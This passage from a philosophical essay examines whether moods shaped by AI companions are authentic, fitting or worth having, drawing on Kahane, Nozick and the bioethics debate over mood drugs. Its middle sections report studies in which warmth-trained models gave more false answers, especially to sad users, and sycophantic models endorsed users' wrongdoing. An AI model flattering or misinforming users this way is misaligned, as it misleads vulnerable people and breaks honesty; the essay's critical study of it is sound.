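One objection to calling an artificially improved mood alien is that other people and institutions have always shaped our feelings. Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou argue in *The Intercepted Self* that people become who they are through parents, siblings, friends and teachers, and that even the categories they use to describe themselves depend on language and culture. If so, nobody has an original set of emotions for a chatbot to displace. A girl with an anxious father, for example, may fear illness all her life and consider that fear part of her nature. Advertisers have taught generations of people to be ashamed of their skin and their breath. It would be odd to call a feeling alien when it comes from an AI system but not when it comes from advertising.

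When comparing AI systems with relatives, it is better to ask how easily a person can notice and resist their influence than how persistent or intimate it is, because no chatbot has yet influenced most people as much as their mothers have. Relatives have lives and opinions of their own, and they disagree with each other. The girl with the anxious father may also have a grandmother who hasn't seen a doctor in decades, and by comparing the two she can begin to see her fear as something she learned.

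Schiller and colleagues point out that an AI assistant, unlike a human one, has no position of its own and exists only in relation to the user's. They are discussing software that answers emails and plans journeys, but the point probably matters more for feelings. A companion that keeps adapting to its user gives him little to compare himself with. The company behind it has its own interests, but he can't argue with it about them as he could with a friend.

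The comparison with advertising does little to support the objection, because many people already resent advertisements that make them ashamed of themselves. If AI systems influence feelings in the same way, we have reason to worry about both.

This reply doesn't apply to every chatbot or justify every family's influence. A woman with a controlling husband may hear only his point of view at home, and a chatbot could offer another by telling her that most husbands don't read their wives' messages. Chatbots also keep transcripts that users can reread, while family conversations are rarely recorded. So a feeling can still be one's own even if an AI system helped to form it. There is more reason for doubt when the system mostly echoes the user and the user has few other people to discuss the feeling with, as is likely for some of the loneliest users.

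### Is comfort worth less if the affection is feigned?

AI companions express affection they may not feel, a problem that did not arise in the debate over drugs. Philosophers disagree about whether an AI system could feel anything. Even if one could, its expressions of affection would be poor evidence that it cared about the user, because designers can set how affectionate it sounds before the first conversation, as the researchers did in the UK trial.

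Battisti (2025), in *Second‑Person Authenticity and the Mediating Role of AI*, discusses a related case in which Jamie has quarrelled with a partner, Kia, and uses ChatGPT to write the messages that end the quarrel. The messages express what Jamie means better than Jamie could have, and Kia is persuaded. Battisti considers three explanations of what is wrong with this and finds none sufficient. Secrecy doesn't fully explain it, because Kia could still mind if Jamie had been open about using ChatGPT. Neither does the lack of effort, because we don't think less of apologies from people who find apologising easy. And using ChatGPT need not show a lack of commitment, since Jamie may have been afraid of saying the wrong thing to someone who matters.

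Battisti's own explanation is that some acts in a relationship get part of their value from who performs them. Kia, for example, wanted the apology to come from Jamie. Battisti calls this second-person authenticity because the other person in the relationship assesses it.

Battisti is writing about AI systems that mediate between two people, not about AI companions. If the idea does extend to companions, their position looks worse than Jamie's. Jamie is at least sorry and has handed over only the wording, but when a companion says that it cares, there may be nobody who cares.

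But much of the comfort people get from a chatbot does not depend on affection. If it correctly tells a frightened man that his symptom is usually harmless, the reassurance is worth as much as it would be from a leaflet or a relative. Feeling heard, the main source of relief in De Freitas's review, can be partly accurate, because a reply that picks up a detail shows that the system has processed what you wrote. But feeling heard also includes the sense that someone cares that you are sad. A friend who stays on the phone until midnight when she has to be up at six gives you good evidence of that, while a chatbot's patience does not, because it gives up nothing by continuing to talk.

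A friend's affection is a source of comfort, but it is also a reason to expect that she will visit you in hospital. If two people sleep equally well, it may make no difference that night who reassured them. But people who discover that someone was paid to be their friend tend to feel that they have lost something, even though the evenings together were as pleasant as they remember, because they wanted to be liked as well as to feel liked. Ifländer and colleagues add that a relationship with an AI system is one-sided in a way that disadvantages the user, who brings real emotional needs to something that has no stake in the relationship and can't be hurt by it.

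So comfort that depends on affection is worth less when the affection is feigned, but it may still be worth having. A user who knows that a companion is software has not been deceived in the way the person with the paid friend was. For someone awake at three in the morning with nobody to ring, the realistic alternative to the app is often lying awake until morning. An app that is honest about being software can keep that person from mistaking its messages for real affection, but it can't supply the affection, just as Jamie couldn't turn ChatGPT's messages into the apology Kia wanted by admitting where they came from.

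## Should feelings fit the facts?

Meilaender's widower, who carries on cheerfully after losing his wife of twenty-five years, may feel entirely like himself. His mood still seems wrong because it doesn't reflect her death. The President's Council had the same worry about mood drugs in 2003, warning that they could prevent people from responding to events "in a fitting way" (quoted in Stanford Law School's *BioSci-Fi*, 2012).

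Kahane, a philosopher at Oxford, examines this worry in his 2011 essay "Reasons to Feel, Reasons to Take Pills." He takes it seriously but concludes that many people would still do better to take a mood drug. His argument is easier to apply to chatbots than most arguments about authenticity because it doesn't assume that anyone has a true self.

### Reasons to feel

Kahane starts with what he calls hedonic reasons, reasons to feel better simply because feeling good is good and feeling bad is bad. They are why we take painkillers. No other kind of reason competes with them in the case of physical pleasure and pain, since it makes no sense to criticise someone for not enjoying his lunch. If only hedonic reasons mattered, anyone who could safely feel better by taking a pill should take it.

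But Kahane thinks we also have affective reasons, which are reasons to feel something because the situation calls for it. A loss calls for grief, and good news calls for pleasure. One objection is that we can't choose our feelings, so we can't have reasons for them. Kahane answers that we can't choose our beliefs either, yet evidence gives us reasons to believe things. Another objection is that feelings matter only because of what they make us do. On this view, indignation matters because it makes us treat wrongdoers appropriately. Kahane replies with the case of a woman who is about to die. She may have reason to feel satisfied with her life, or to feel affection for other people, even though she will never act on these feelings.

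Most philosophers of emotion would now accept this much. Silva (2022), in *Emotions and their Reasons*, calls it commonplace to think that there are reasons for emotions, but says it is largely an open question what it takes to respond to those reasons. Philosophers also disagree about what makes an emotion fit. Pál-Wallin (2025), in *Affective Engagement*, rejects the usual view that an emotion fits when it represents its object accurately. These disputes probably don't undermine Kahane's argument, because it depends only on the claim that some feelings suit a situation better than others.

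Hedonic and affective reasons often conflict, most clearly in grief. Grief can be excruciating, so we have a hedonic reason to get rid of it. Yet Kahane thinks few of us would approve of someone who took a holiday to avoid grieving for a person they loved. Such a person would have lost touch with what matters, rather like someone who enters Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that supplies pleasant experiences in place of a real life. So the affective reason to grieve takes priority. We still comfort the bereaved because they are in pain, and we try to relieve grief that is longer or more intense than the loss warrants.

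Kahane then considers a man who has been fired and is becoming more and more unhappy. Some people would say he should take a mood drug if he is depressed. Kahane thinks that when we call such a man depressed, we are mainly judging that he feels worse than his situation warrants, or has felt bad for too long, rather than making a medical judgement. A checklist of symptoms can't settle whether that is true. If it is, he has good reason to take the drug. But if his unhappiness is about right for what has happened to him, it seems wrong for him to take it.

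### Kahane's two objections to mood drugs

This gives Kahane two objections to mood drugs. The more obvious one is that they make people feel contrary to reason, by making them feel good, or at least neutral, when they ought to feel bad. The cheerful widower would be an example if a drug had made him cheerful.

The other objection is mere conformity. Suppose a woman whose life is going well takes a pill that makes her happy. Her happiness suits her circumstances, but she feels it because of the pill, not because her life is going well. Kahane compares this with a pill that gives someone a true belief about an important matter. The person isn't justified in holding the belief, because it isn't based on any evidence.

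Kahane's first reply is that mere conformity, though second best, is better than nothing. He imagines someone whose traditional upbringing leaves them unable to believe in evolution, however much evidence they see. It might be better for that person to believe it because of a pill than not to believe it. Likewise, if an emotional inhibition prevents a man from grieving, it would be better for him to grieve with the help of a drug than not to grieve. Kahane adds that such people are still responding to their reasons indirectly, because they take the pill to reach the right state of mind.

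He also doubts that people on mood drugs always merely conform. A drug that improves someone's mood may make it easier for them to notice and appreciate good things. If a woman on the drug enjoys her daughter's visit more because she is paying more attention to her daughter, her pleasure is a real response to the visit. Kahane suggests that some psychotherapy could do worse by this standard, because a therapy that focuses on reducing negative thoughts might only weaken someone's capacity to respond to bad things.

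Neither reply deals with drugs that make people feel contrary to reason, and Kahane concedes that this sometimes happens. He considers, but rejects as too quick, the reply that we don't know what we ought to feel overall, such as whether strong emotions are better than measured ones, or whether we should feel joy and sadness together or one at a time. He rejects it because we can know that a bereaved person ought to grieve without having a complete theory of feeling.

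Kahane's better reply is that our feelings should give priority to good over bad. There is so much suffering in the world that if we felt bad about all of it in proportion, we would never be cheerful, and most of us think that would be the wrong way to live. When we act, we usually think it more important to relieve misery than to make happy people happier. Kahane thinks the priority is reversed for feelings, and that we should generally focus on the good. A drug that improves mood therefore pushes most people's feelings in the right direction, even if it occasionally stops them from feeling bad when they should.

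Finally, he argues that our emotional lives were never in good order. People's happiness depends considerably on their genes. They also adapt to events, and tend to return to their usual cheerfulness or gloom after winning the lottery, losing a spouse or losing both legs. Kahane accepts some exceptions, such as constant noise, which people don't get used to, and close relationships, which seem to have lasting benefits. Pessimists may not see the world more accurately than anyone else. A mood drug can't corrupt a pure responsiveness to reasons, because people never had it, and the drug might help those who are gloomy by nature respond better to what is good in their lives.

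### Where the replies are weakest

The claim that a drug helps people appreciate good things depends on evidence, as Kahane says, and the evidence from healthy volunteers doesn't support it. Paroxetine reduced their unpleasant feelings but did not increase their pleasant ones, and the volunteer who stopped thinking about good and bad sounds less responsive. Kahane knew that antidepressants seem to work mainly on negative emotion and answered that having less of it leaves more room for positive emotion, but more room for positive emotion would not by itself make people better at responding to what deserves it.

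The priority of good over bad is plausible as a general outlook, but it rests mostly on intuition and doesn't settle particular cases. Kahane claims only that mood drugs would make many people's feelings fit better on balance. A woman might be right to be cheerful over her lifetime but wrong to be cheerful at her brother's funeral. An SSRI works too slowly and too generally for her to suspend its effects just for the funeral.

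The argument from adaptation is weaker still. It shows that our feelings often fail to fit the facts, but not that a mood drug would make them fit better. Kahane points out that bereaved people tend to grieve much less than they expected to and thought they should. If they were right about how much they should grieve, a drug that cheered them up would make their feelings fit worse. He does mention "negative mood enhancement," a treatment to make people feel worse when they have reason to, and notes that we count it as an achievement when someone in therapy finally grieves for a childhood loss. His argument therefore works best for people who are gloomy by temperament and have little reason to be.

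### Wasserman and Liao's conditions

In 2008, David Wasserman and Matthew Liao asked when a drug-induced emotion is authentic. According to Liao's summary in *Neuroethics*, they argued that such an emotion can be as much one's own as any other, although people who use drugs this way may lose opportunities for self-knowledge.

Gordon (2022), in *Cognitive enhancement and authenticity*, sets out their four conditions:

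- **Responsiveness.** The emotion typically changes when the facts change. If you are hurt by a friend's insult and then learn that she never said it, the hurt should fade.
- **Non-exclusivity.** It leaves room for other emotions. Someone can be delighted about a new job and sad about a sister's break-up on the same day.
- **Proportionality.** Its strength depends on its object, so that the death of a stranger doesn't cause as much grief as the death of a close friend.
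- **Lack of alienation.** The person does not feel cut off from who they were before, unless they deliberately chose to change how they respond.

An emotion that fails one of these requirements is less authentic, so authenticity comes in degrees. Wasserman and Liao also considered requiring emotions to be spontaneous but decided against it. Someone who is angry with his partner may remind himself of her good qualities until he feels affectionate again, and it would be odd to call that affection fake.

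Gordon adapts these conditions to beliefs, though she does not insist that they are exactly right. In her version, a belief held because of a drug or brain implant is authentic only if the person would give it up when they met good evidence against it. A brainwashed person's beliefs fail this test, but a belief that someone remembers only because of a memory drug can pass, since the drug may preserve the belief without making it harder to revise. Gordon also requires that the person's confidence can rise or fall with the evidence, that the belief doesn't take up disproportionate attention, and that it doesn't alienate them from their former self unless they chose the change.

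Her version is useful for AI, though she does not discuss chatbots, because a chatbot often changes a mood by changing a belief. Suppose a man feels better after a chatbot tells him that his friends have forgiven him. If he learned that they hadn't, he would lose both the belief and the relief. Both therefore pass the test of responsiveness, even if the chatbot had no grounds for what it told him. The conditions only test whether a person would respond to the facts, so he can meet them when nobody is giving him the facts. This gap hardly matters for a pill, but with a chatbot we also have to check the information.

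### Friendlier models make more mistakes

A chatbot can give someone true reasons for hope, which no drug can do. If a woman fears that a lump must be cancer, it can tell her that most such lumps are harmless and that she should still see a doctor. Her relief would be a response to a fact, rather than merely matching it. But a chatbot can produce the same relief by saying something false, and there is now evidence that training a model to sound kinder makes this more likely.

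Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five language models, including GPT-4o and two versions of Llama, to be warmer. They had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies from 1,617 real conversations in a more empathetic and informal style, with instructions to keep the meaning and facts the same. They trained each model on the rewritten replies, then compared it with the original model on questions with clear right answers, covering trivia, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

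The warm models made more mistakes than the original models on all four sets of questions. The increase ranged from 4.9 percentage points on trivia to 8.6 on medicine, and averaged 7.4. These are large increases, since the original models had error rates of between 4% and 35%. (The paper's abstract gives larger increases, of 10 to 30 points.) The Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the same title (2026) uses the myth that coughing can prevent a heart attack as an example. Most models identify this as a hoax, but a warmer one might call coughing an "interesting response" to a heart attack.

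The most worrying result is that the warm models gave the most additional false answers when users were sad, and so likely to want comfort. The researchers added short personal remarks to some questions, in which the user mentioned feeling sad, angry or happy, or expressed admiration for the model. The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when users said they were sad and shrank to 5.2 when they expressed admiration. Warm models were also about 40% more likely to agree when a user stated a false belief.

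Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on general knowledge and mathematics tests, except for the smallest model, so the training had not simply made them less capable. They gave shorter answers, but this explained very little of the difference in mistakes. The researchers also retrained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, concise style, and the cold models made about as many mistakes as the originals or fewer. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, had similar but smaller and less consistent effects.

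All five models date from 2024, and companies may use better methods to make their current chatbots friendly. The questions also had answers that anyone could look up, but people who want consolation usually ask things like whether they were a bad mother. Ibrahim and colleagues found only early signs that warm models were too agreeable about personal matters as well. Still, the result is consistent with the UK trial of relationship-seeking AI, where sycophancy rose with friendliness.

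### Flattery after a quarrel

The best evidence about personal matters comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026). On average, the 11 leading models tested approved of what users had done 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that all of these posters were in the wrong, but the models took the poster's side 51% of the time.

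The models' flattery was often tactful. In one example from Stanford (2026), a user asked if he was wrong to have pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed. The model replied, "Your actions, while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship. A reply like this is easy to mistake for an impartial opinion, and participants in the experiments often described flattering models as "objective" or "fair."

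Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict where the forum had ruled against them, and read a reply that either approved of their actions or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with a model for eight turns. The model was sycophantic for half of them and critical for the other half.

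| | Increase in feeling "in the right" | Decrease in willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, tone of reply also varied | 62% | 28% |
| Imagined conflict, human or AI label also varied | 43% | 21% |
| Real conflict, live conversation | 25% | 10% |

These figures compare people who got flattering replies with people who got critical ones. Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict, and 75% of those who had read critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read flattering ones. Yet people rated the flattering replies as better and said they were more likely to return for more of them. A chatbot that made users feel appropriately guilty would be a kind of negative mood enhancer, and these ratings suggest it would not be popular.

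Guilt is a good test of whether feelings fit the facts, because it is unpleasant but often warranted. In the imagined conflicts, flattery plausibly gave people feelings that didn't fit the facts, since impartial readers had judged them to be in the wrong. The evidence from real conflicts is less clear, because nobody checked who had been at fault. The critical model's replies condemned people's actions just as the flattering model's replies endorsed them, so some participants may have been in the right and been led to apologise for nothing. There was also no neutral model for comparison, partly because people tended to take neutral replies as approval. The experiment does show that people's views of their own quarrels moved towards the view in the model's replies.

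Strangers on Reddit may also be the wrong comparison for a chatbot. In a reply to a letter from Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026), Cheng and colleagues accept that any single human standard is imperfect, because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. They do not know whether close friends would agree with users more or less than strangers did. But even if friends were as flattering as the chatbot, it would not be fitting for someone to feel innocent after lying to his girlfriend for two years.

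In one experiment, the researchers varied the tone of the reply separately from its content. A warm, human-like tone had no significant effect on how right people felt or on whether they wanted to make amends. Together with the warmth study, this suggests that a kind manner doesn't mislead people by itself, but that training a model to have one may also change what it tells them. It may be possible to build a chatbot that is both kind and truthful. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists, though they don't know whether this would work.

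The reply also influenced people's judgements just as much when they thought it came from an AI as when they thought it came from a person, even though they trusted the AI less. So telling users that a companion is software probably won't protect them from its flattery.

### Losing a job through one's own mistake

Kahane's example of a man who has lost his job is good for comparing these kinds of comfort, especially if the loss is his own fault. Suppose he is a payroll clerk who skipped a required check and emailed everyone's salary to the whole company. He reported it within minutes, but his employer fired him. That night he feels ashamed of exposing his colleagues' private information and is convinced that nobody will ever hire him again. His shame fits what he did, but his despair doesn't fit his prospects, because he has twelve good years of work behind him and payroll clerks are in demand.

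He might take a hypothetical pill that works within the hour. It would reduce his despair and shame together, because it can't act on one alone. Insofar as it removes the shame, it makes him feel contrary to reason. He should feel less despair, but here the pill makes him merely conform to reason, since he still has no better idea of his prospects. Kahane's reply about second best has some force here. If the clerk is too frightened to think, taking the pill may be better than lying awake, and he may be able to consider his prospects sensibly in the morning.

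Honest consolation from a chatbot could avoid both objections. It might say that his colleagues have a right to be upset, that he did the right thing by owning up at once, and that one mistake in twelve years rarely ends a career. He would then be less afraid, for good reason, and still ashamed. But the chatbot has to stick to claims it has evidence for. If it promised him a new job within a month, he would be relying on a guess. Honest consolation also leaves him feeling fairly bad, so judged by hedonic reasons alone, it is probably the least effective of the four.

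Flattering consolation would also get rid of the shame. The chatbot might tell him that a decent company would have had software to prevent this, and that his manager had set him up to fail. He would then feel innocent when he isn't, which is contrary to reason, but he would have what looks to him like a good reason. This differs from mere conformity, where someone feels the right thing for no reason, as a person on a pill might. Kahane devised his objections for pills, which don't make claims, so they don't cover this case. The false reason could also do more damage than a pill, because he might repeat it at his next interview or decide that he owes his colleagues no apology.

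The chatbot could also be right by luck. If the company had in fact ignored warnings about its software for years, the clerk would have a true belief and a feeling that fits it. But if the chatbot would have blamed the company whatever the facts, he has no better grounds for feeling innocent than someone who got the belief from Kahane's pill. This is closer to mere conformity, though the fault lies in how the chatbot chose its reply, not in how the clerk responded.

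Or he might ignore the subject and watch comedy videos until two in the morning, with an app choosing each one. This is less contrary to reason than taking the pill. Kahane distinguishes an emotion, which is a disposition, from the feelings it produces at particular moments, so someone can be angry with a friend without feeling angry just then. The clerk can likewise be ashamed of what he did and still laugh at a video. He isn't merely conforming either, since he is laughing at something funny. Distraction becomes a problem only if it lasts so long that his shame disappears before he has acted on it, and an app that always has another video ready makes that easier.

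By Kahane's standards, honest consolation is the best of the four and an evening of distraction is harmless. The pill is defensible if the despair is much worse than the shame. Flattery is the hardest to defend, although the clerk might struggle to tell it from honest consolation, since both would sound friendly and offer reasons.

Even an honest consoler may sometimes be right to leave things out. Kahane suggests in a footnote that when someone is suffering badly enough, we may stop giving priority to affective reasons, as we do when we keep very bad news from a person who is already miserable. If the clerk were desperate, a chatbot could reasonably wait until another day to mention his colleagues. But it could do this without telling him that he had done nothing wrong, and Ibrahim and colleagues' results suggest that a model trained to be warm is most likely to say false things to the saddest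 users.

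## Is engineered contentment worth having?

Someone can accept that a good mood doesn't fit the facts and still want to keep it. The payroll clerk might admit he ought to feel ashamed but say he would rather sleep. He wants engineered contentment, which is satisfaction that comes from changing how a person feels rather than the circumstances the feeling is about. It might be bad for him even if he enjoys it, or it might be good for him but bad for other people, because contented people may stop trying to change things that need changing.

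### The experience machine

The philosopher Robert Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagined a machine that could give you any experience you wanted. You would think you were writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. You could choose two years of experiences at a time, and once inside you wouldn't know you were there. Everyone else could plug in too, so nobody would need you outside.

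Nozick was arguing against hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life good or bad for the person living it. If hedonism is true, you should plug in to the experience machine. Nozick thought we would refuse, because we want to do things and not just experience doing them. We also want to be a certain kind of person, and someone who has floated in a tank for years is neither brave nor cowardly. And we want contact with a reality that people did not make.

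In 1989 Nozick added more everyday examples. Few of us would want our children to take pride in their art if the critics were only pretending to admire it, or to enjoy a marriage to a secretly unfaithful spouse, even if they never found out. He concluded that we want some of our emotions to fit the facts, an idea close to what Kahane later called affective reasons. But Nozick was asking about a whole life, and he thought the experience machine's pleasures could be "quite acceptable in limited doses."

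In Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932), people take a drug called soma whenever something upsets them. *Beyond Therapy* (2003), a report by the President's Council on Bioethics, likens soma to cocaine without the side effects or the addiction. The drug makes people feel happy whatever their lives are like. The Council objects that it leaves them unable to long for anything, so they never find out what they are missing.

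### A pill instead of a tank

People seem more willing to take a mood-enhancing pill than to enter the experience machine. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) found that 29% of participants would enter the machine, but 53% would take a pill that made their experiences more pleasant. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* gives two explanations. People are used to taking pills, and, more importantly, the pill does not cut them off from the world as the machine does. Someone who takes it still sees real friends and reads real news. They give up only feelings that fit the situation, because they feel better than it warrants.

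This suggests that many people care more about contact with reality than about whether their feelings are appropriate. But 47% refused the pill. Some of them may have wanted their feelings to fit the facts, and others may just dislike drugs. Hindriks and Douven also offered a pill that would improve people's general functioning, and 89% said they would take it. People apparently prefer help with living their lives to help with feeling good about them, although they may also expect better functioning to make them happier.

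These answers are about imaginary products, and a popular choice can be a bad one. But they do show that an aversion to the tank is not by itself a reason to reject a mood drug or a chatbot, since neither replaces the world with a false one.

### The hedonist's reply

Hedonists can argue that people refuse the machine for reasons unrelated to the value of reality. Weijers, in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, blames status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. Felipe De Brigard tested this in 2010 by reversing the choice. He told American undergraduates they had been in a machine all along and asked whether they wanted to stay. Vlad reports the results in *Re-examining Nozick's Experience Machine in View of Emerging AI Companions*.

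| What the students learned about their life outside | Chose to stay in the machine |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% |
| It is not at all like the life they know | 59% |
| They are a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |
| They are in a maximum-security prison | 87% |

If people simply valued reality, most of them should have wanted to leave the machine. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still argues that status quo bias and fear of risk may explain why people turn down Nozick's offer. Weijers found something similar. When he asked people Nozick's original question about themselves, 84% refused to plug in, but when he asked them to choose for a stranger who had already spent half her life in a machine, 55% chose the machine for her.

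These results show that the original refusals are weak evidence, but they support hedonism less than they seem to. More than half of the students who knew nothing about life outside would have given up a pleasant life for an unknown one, even though status quo bias should have made them stay. Those who stayed may not have been choosing pleasure, since leaving would mean losing everyone they knew. For this reason, Weijers (2018) set out in *Experience Machine Experiments* to test relationships as an alternative to reality.

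Another approach is to compare two lives that feel exactly the same, one real and one inside a machine. Rowland (2017) described such a choice in *Our Intuitions About the Experience Machine*, and more than 90% of people said that a stranger should pick the real life. However, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that he did not let them answer that the two lives were equally good. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer have a better reply on the hedonist's behalf. The real life helps other people and the simulated one helps nobody, so we may prefer the real life on moral grounds and mistake this for a judgement about what is good for the person living it. If they are right, engineered contentment could be good for the person who has it, though by the same reasoning it could be bad for everyone else.

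Actual AI companions are an easier case for hedonists than Nozick's experience machine, which works perfectly by definition. Companions relieve loneliness for an evening, but trials have not found that they make healthy people happier in the long run. Hedonists have to count later loneliness as well as immediate relief, so they could advise against heavy use even if they place no value on contact with reality.

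### AI companions as experience machines

Vlad thinks Nozick made his experience machine too easy to refuse. Two years in a tank would mean abandoning one's children or an elderly parent, and the tank sounds horrible. People would find it much harder to turn down a machine they could use for an hour or two, with their memories intact, and leave whenever they liked. They might try it as a joke, then use it to unwind after work. Ordinary life would seem duller. They would neglect their friends, become lonelier and go back to the machine for comfort, always telling themselves they could stop. Vlad argues that Replika fits this description well, and that many other apps work in much the same way.

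Vlad is making a prediction, and the evidence so far suggests that most users don't slide this far. In the one-year study of Character.AI users, continued use was associated with only very slightly lower wellbeing. Vlad's prediction may better fit the people on Reddit who say they have tried and failed to quit a chatbot. The user of this machine also knows what it is and still goes to work in the morning, so an evening with Replika is more like taking the experience pill than climbing into the tank. These features make the machine tempting, but they also make it less objectionable by Nozick's standards.

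Nozick's example of the deceived children is a better guide to what can go wrong. Suppose a woman shows her poems to a companion that calls every one of them wonderful. She enjoys the praise because she thinks the poems are good, and she wants them to be good, much like the artist whose critics are pretending. The companion doesn't laugh at her afterwards, but that would be little comfort if she learned that it praised everything. This objection is to flattery, so it wouldn't apply to a companion that gave her an honest opinion.

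In *Happiness in the AI age*, Verhoef and Ugar (2026) raise an objection that would apply even if the AI were honest. They follow the French philosopher Paul Ricoeur, who thought happiness consists of individual fulfilment, friendship with people close to us and just relations with people we will never meet. They argue that an AI system or social robot cannot be the "other" in these relationships, though they leave open whether it could be a "virtual other." On this view, someone content with only an AI companion lacks part of happiness. They also cite the Harvard Study of Adult Development, which associates strong social ties with longer life and greater satisfaction. But a hedonist can accept that finding and say that friends matter only because of how they make us feel.

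The objection is more convincing when it is about what the user can do. Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel companionship*, point out that an AI companion has no needs, so its user never has the chance to help it. A man who drives a friend home after her operation has helped her. If he comforts a companion that says it has had a bad day, he only has the experience of being kind, which is what Nozick said we don't want to settle for. Still, this counts against a companion only if it replaces the friend, because most of what we enjoy in an evening helps nobody, and we don't usually think the evening was wasted.

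### Unhappiness as a correct reading of one's life

Huxley worried at least as much about the society that soma holds together as about the people who take it. When a crowd of workers riots over its soma ration, the police spray the drug into the air and play a recording of a tender voice begging everyone to be happy. Within minutes the rioters are hugging one another, though nothing about their working lives has changed.

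Carl Elliott, who spoke after Kramer at the Council's meeting in 2002, had a similar worry about contented Americans. He borrowed an example from the novelist Walker Percy. Two men in Short Hills, New Jersey, have rewarding jobs and good relationships, but one feels at home there and the other feels homeless. A psychiatrist using a depression questionnaire would say the first man is better off. Percy doubted this, because some lives ought to make a person feel alienated, and the second man may have noticed something about his life that the first has missed. Elliott described such a man as being in a predicament rather than as a patient with a problem. He worried more about happy consumers who feel no alienation at all.

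Elliott (2021) makes the point as a joke in *Sisyphus Gets a Prescription*. Sisyphus, condemned by the gods to push a boulder up a mountain for eternity, is burned out. His workplace wellness programme has suggested an online yoga class. His doctor has prescribed Zoloft, an SSRI, and Ativan, a sedative, and there is excellent trial evidence that they work in "mortals condemned to perform futile work for eternity." Yet Sisyphus hasn't collected his pills, though he knows his reluctance makes no sense. The joke works because the pills wouldn't free him from the boulder, which is the source of his trouble.

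But Sisyphus is an awkward example for anyone who thinks that unhappiness leads people to improve their lives, because he can't improve his. The man in Short Hills could sell his house or change his job, but Sisyphus would still have to push the rock after another thousand years of misery. The only reason left for him to refuse the pills is that despair is the right response to his situation. That reason has some weight, but many of us would think it cruel to insist on it.

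Another question is who decides that a life is empty. Elliott mentions golf on Saturdays and shopping at the mall. A man who enjoys both may have friends at the golf club and may not think shopping matters much, and a philosopher's distaste for his weekends is not evidence that he ought to be unhappy.

### What discontent is for

The President's Council on Bioethics relied more on the idea that unhappiness is useful than on the idea that it can be accurate. In a passage on "what sorrow teaches and what discontent provokes," it compared psychic pain with the pain that makes us pull a hand away from a hot stove. Shame at behaving badly gives us a reason to behave better, anxiety before an important meeting makes us prepare, and grief can make us more sympathetic to others who suffer. If a drug made us pleased with ourselves whatever we did, we would have little reason to improve or to risk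 loving anyone.

The Council did not think people should seek out misery, and saw nothing noble in severe depression. It also accepted that SSRIs are not soma, because people who take them still feel sad and angry, and that in many patients the drugs probably restore the connection between feelings and life. It worried about people whose emotions already work properly, because a drug might bring them "easy self-satisfaction" when they needed energy.

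Kramer's cases suggest instead that a drug can help someone change a bleak life. One of his patients, whom he calls Sally, was a shy woman of 41 whose uncle had sexually abused her as a child. She had no close friends and had been stuck in one job for eighteen years. On Prozac she negotiated a promotion, went out with several men and married one of them. Her misery had accurately reflected her circumstances, but for decades it had not moved her to change them. Relief from fear gave her the confidence to act. The Council itself retells her story and accepts that the drug did not make her happy directly, since her happiness had much to do with her husband and her job.

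Kramer also told the Council that low mood may be an out-of-date signal. On one theory, which he offered only as an illustration, mild depression once saved energy by keeping people in the cave when food was scarce. That response doesn't help someone who has to go to work. The Council's comparison with the hot stove assumes that bad feelings point to what is wrong and make people respond to it. Sally's fear doesn't fit that assumption, because it extended to centipedes and cockroaches and mostly made her stay at home.

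Like Tess, Sally is a single case, and she was seriously depressed by the time Kramer treated her. Her case shows that relief can lead to change, but not that it usually does. Elliott acknowledged that SSRIs might help an alienated consumer take charge of his life, but said that other research, and what he heard from friends and colleagues, pointed to apathy in at least some people. Both could be true, because someone too miserable or frightened to act may do more after some relief, while someone mildly dissatisfied may do less.

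Charles Krauthammer, a psychiatrist turned columnist who sat on the Council, thought the answer might also depend on how many people took the drug. He would not refuse Prozac to a melancholy person who wanted to feel better, but he thought it would have been catastrophic if everyone could have taken a pill for grief after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Leon Kass, the chairman, replied that the world would not obviously be worse if many people moved from one normal state to another. Krauthammer's example is extreme, because a pill that abolished a nation's grief would be much stronger than Prozac. But he is right that a choice reasonable for each person can have bad effects when millions make it.

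### Loneliness and its causes

Loneliness is a good test of these arguments because it seems to be the kind of feeling the Council had in mind. It signals that people lack company and motivates them to look for it. If an AI companion removes the feeling without supplying the company, it may work like a pill that suppresses hunger in someone who needs to eat.

Muldoon and Parke argue that much loneliness also has social causes. People meet face to face less often than they used to, and governments have spent less on mental health services, welfare and places where people can gather. Companies then offer lonely people subscriptions to AI companions. Muldoon and Parke think this encourages people to treat a collective problem as a private one and distracts from its causes. They call the result "cruel companionship," after the cultural theorist Lauren Berlant's idea of cruel optimism, people's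 attachment to something that promises happiness but gets in the way of it. In their view, a companion gives its user just enough comfort to cope, which delays efforts to address the causes of loneliness.

William May, another member of the Council, had similarly argued that traditional societies had rituals for mourning, and that people without them may depend too much on medication to deal with grief in private. His remark suggests that even effective comfort can be a poor substitute for something people used to do together.

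Muldoon and Parke's argument is mainly theoretical, and they say that these dynamics don't affect every user. They also leave out general assistants such as ChatGPT, which far more people use for emotional support. Comfort from companions would help preserve the social causes of loneliness only if it made lonely people less inclined to seek change, and if those people would otherwise have done something that brought change about. The second condition is doubtful, because loneliness often makes people withdraw, and withdrawn people seem less likely to join a campaign to reopen a library, for example.

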